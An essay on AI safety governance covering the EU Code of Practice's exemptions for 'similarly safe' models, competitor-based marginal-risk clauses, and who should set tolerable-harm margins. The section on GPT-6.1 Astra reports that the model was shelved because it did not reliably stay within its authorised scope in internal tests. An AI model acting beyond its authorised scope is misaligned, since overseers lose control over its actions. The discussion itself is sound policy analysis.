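### What a developer gains from the status

The publication of safety summaries is the best-known duty that falls away, but the exemption from external evaluation is probably more important.

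| Duty under the Code | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for the risk concerned |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risk concerned |
| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
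| Publish a summary of the report on the model | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all the company's models have the status |

The developer still has to assess the risks itself, decide whether they are acceptable, send its report to the AI Office and report serious incidents. The exemptions save effort on models that should add little danger, which leaves outside experts more time to examine new and more capable ones. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the provision on safer models "pretty broad ranging" and says it is one of the clauses that focus the Code on the frontier.

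Outside evaluators are the most likely to discover that a claim of similarity is wrong. But a developer that underestimates its candidate's abilities could conclude that the candidate is similarly safe and so never have anyone else test it. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having evaluators check a random sample of the models that claim the exemption from outside evaluation.

A reference can also lose its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on the old one, or to complete the duties it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the new evidence concerns a serious danger, though the developer's general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies during that period.

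### Judging a model by what competitors have released

Under Appendix 2, a developer normally compares a candidate with one of its own models. Other rules refer to *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other developers' models. For example, the Code does not require a developer to follow the Code's security measures against theft for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

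Some companies have adopted broader clauses. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the reduction publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

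Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

Marginal reasoning is correct where a refusal would only send the user to another model that is as useful, as easy to find and likely to remain available. But a second dangerous model makes the first company's mistake harder to correct, because users can switch models when that company improves its safeguards.

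The main criticism is that these clauses tie safety to industry practice instead of to how much harm is tolerable. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a compliance rate up to 1 percentage point above the other's latest. If each new model's rate is 0.9 points higher than its rival's, the rate rises from 4% to 13% after ten releases. Every release would have passed a comparison with the market, and the rate would have more than tripled without either company deciding to allow that.

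OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor would prevent this, if OpenAI kept it and could measure both companies' safeguards. The promise amounts to a margin below zero, because OpenAI would have to be better than its competitor, not just not much worse. The security exemption in the Code is also stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority rule, since the model has to be less capable than one already available. But a single developer that publishes a powerful model can still lower the standard for everyone else. A competitor's model is therefore a poor substitute for an absolute limit, though it is useful for estimating how much additional harm a release would cause.

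### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a developer can act on a bad propensity result quickly and against its commercial interest.

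The reported reason contains no number. "Not reliably" could describe a model that exceeds its authority in one run in five or one in a thousand. It is also unclear whether OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor or with a fixed standard. Unless OpenAI publishes the rate it found and the rate it would have accepted, outsiders cannot tell whether a revised model has met the standard this one failed or a different one.

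A comparison with the previous model might also have been too lenient here. Given the UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-6 Astra with its filters off, a successor that was "no worse" would still have been concerning. OpenAI needs an absolute limit as well as a margin for this kind of behaviour.

### Comparing the people who might decide

Five groups could plausibly set the margin, but each is well suited to only part of the task. The table is a judgement about how each would usually perform.

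| Who decides | Knowledge | Incentive | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best knowledge of the model and its users | Profits from a release, so tends to prefer a wide margin | Weak, because others bear much of the risk | Days or weeks |
| Regulator | Relies on disclosure, but can compare developers | May fear blame for a disaster, or pressure from industry | Strong if a law gives it the task | Months or years |
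| Standards body | Broad expertise, much of it from industry | Depends on who pays for and attends its meetings | Moderate | Usually years |
| Independent evaluator | Good knowledge of tests, less of users | May depend on developers for fees and access | Weak on how much harm is tolerable | Weeks or months |
| Affected public | Knows which harms matter most to it, but little about tests | Bears the harm and shares some of the benefits | Strong | Slow |

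The developer's knowledge is hard to replace, because only the company running a service can easily count harmful requests, and it usually knows the most about how to bring out a model's abilities. But the developer should not have the final say on a margin that determines whether it can sell its product. Samwald and colleagues recommend a partial remedy within the company, which is to put one executive in charge of monitoring risk and give that person no responsibility for research or products. That executive could also propose the margin.

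Regulators can refuse a poor justification and see whether two developers have made inconsistent assumptions about the same danger, but they are slow. The FDA took from 2010 to 2016 to finalize its draft guidance, and an AI developer might release many models in that time. The EU's Code took only about a year to draft, but it leaves the tolerance undefined. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

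A standards body could define the tests, the confidence level and the method of calculating a margin. Industry experts have much to contribute on these technical questions, but they have less authority to decide how many additional victims of fraud are acceptable. If most of the body's members work for developers, the margins may also depend too much on what companies can afford to test.

Independent evaluators are most useful for checking the developer's evidence. The Code requires them to be financially and managerially independent of the developer, and it forbids developers from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules on access and disclosure. Under those rules, a developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. Even with these protections, evaluators do not represent the public, so they should not decide alone how much harm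 is tolerable.

The people who would suffer the harm have the strongest claim to decide how much harm, and what type, is acceptable. Drug companies can consult patients' representatives, but AI has no group as easy to identify, because the potential victims of an epidemic include everyone. A legislature or a representative panel could speak for them on that question, though neither could sensibly choose between 0.5 and 0.6 points on a benchmark.

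### Separating the tolerable harm from the margin

The work is easier to divide once the tolerable harm and the margin are decided separately. In the earlier formula, *H*, the tolerable number of additional harmful events a year, is a political choice, while the number of harmful requests and the chance that a harmful answer leads to harm are empirical estimates.

A public authority could set *H* for each kind of harm after consulting the people at risk. It would not need to set *H* again for every model, because the number of fraud victims that people will tolerate does not change when a developer releases a new version. Only the margin needs frequent recalculation, and the developer can do that with its latest figures. This answers much of the objection that public institutions are too slow.

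Suppose a developer proposes the 0.5-point margin from the earlier example, which assumes that 1 harmful answer in 10,000 leads to harm. An independent evaluator thinks the rate is 1 in 5,000, which would reduce the margin to 0.25 points. They can then argue about the evidence for each estimate. If they cannot agree, the regulator should use the smaller margin until the developer provides better data, because the developer is the one asking to impose the risk.

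A regulator also has to consider the total across companies. If ten developers are each allowed 0.5 events a year, the total can reach 5 a year without any of them exceeding its limit. No developer can fairly decide how to divide a smaller total among its competitors. The regulator could divide it by number of users, for example, or reserve part of it for new companies.

Public authorities may be reluctant to name a tolerable number of victims, although US regulators have set comparable limits for rocket launches and heart drugs. For catastrophic risks, estimates of the chance of harm may be too uncertain to support a margin. The regulator could then set an absolute limit on capability and require stronger safeguards for any model that might exceed it.

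Where no regulator has this authority, a developer can invite independent evaluators to challenge its proposed margin before it tests the candidate, and publish their objections with the result. The developer would still make the final decision, but changing the margin to suit the candidate would be much harder to hide.
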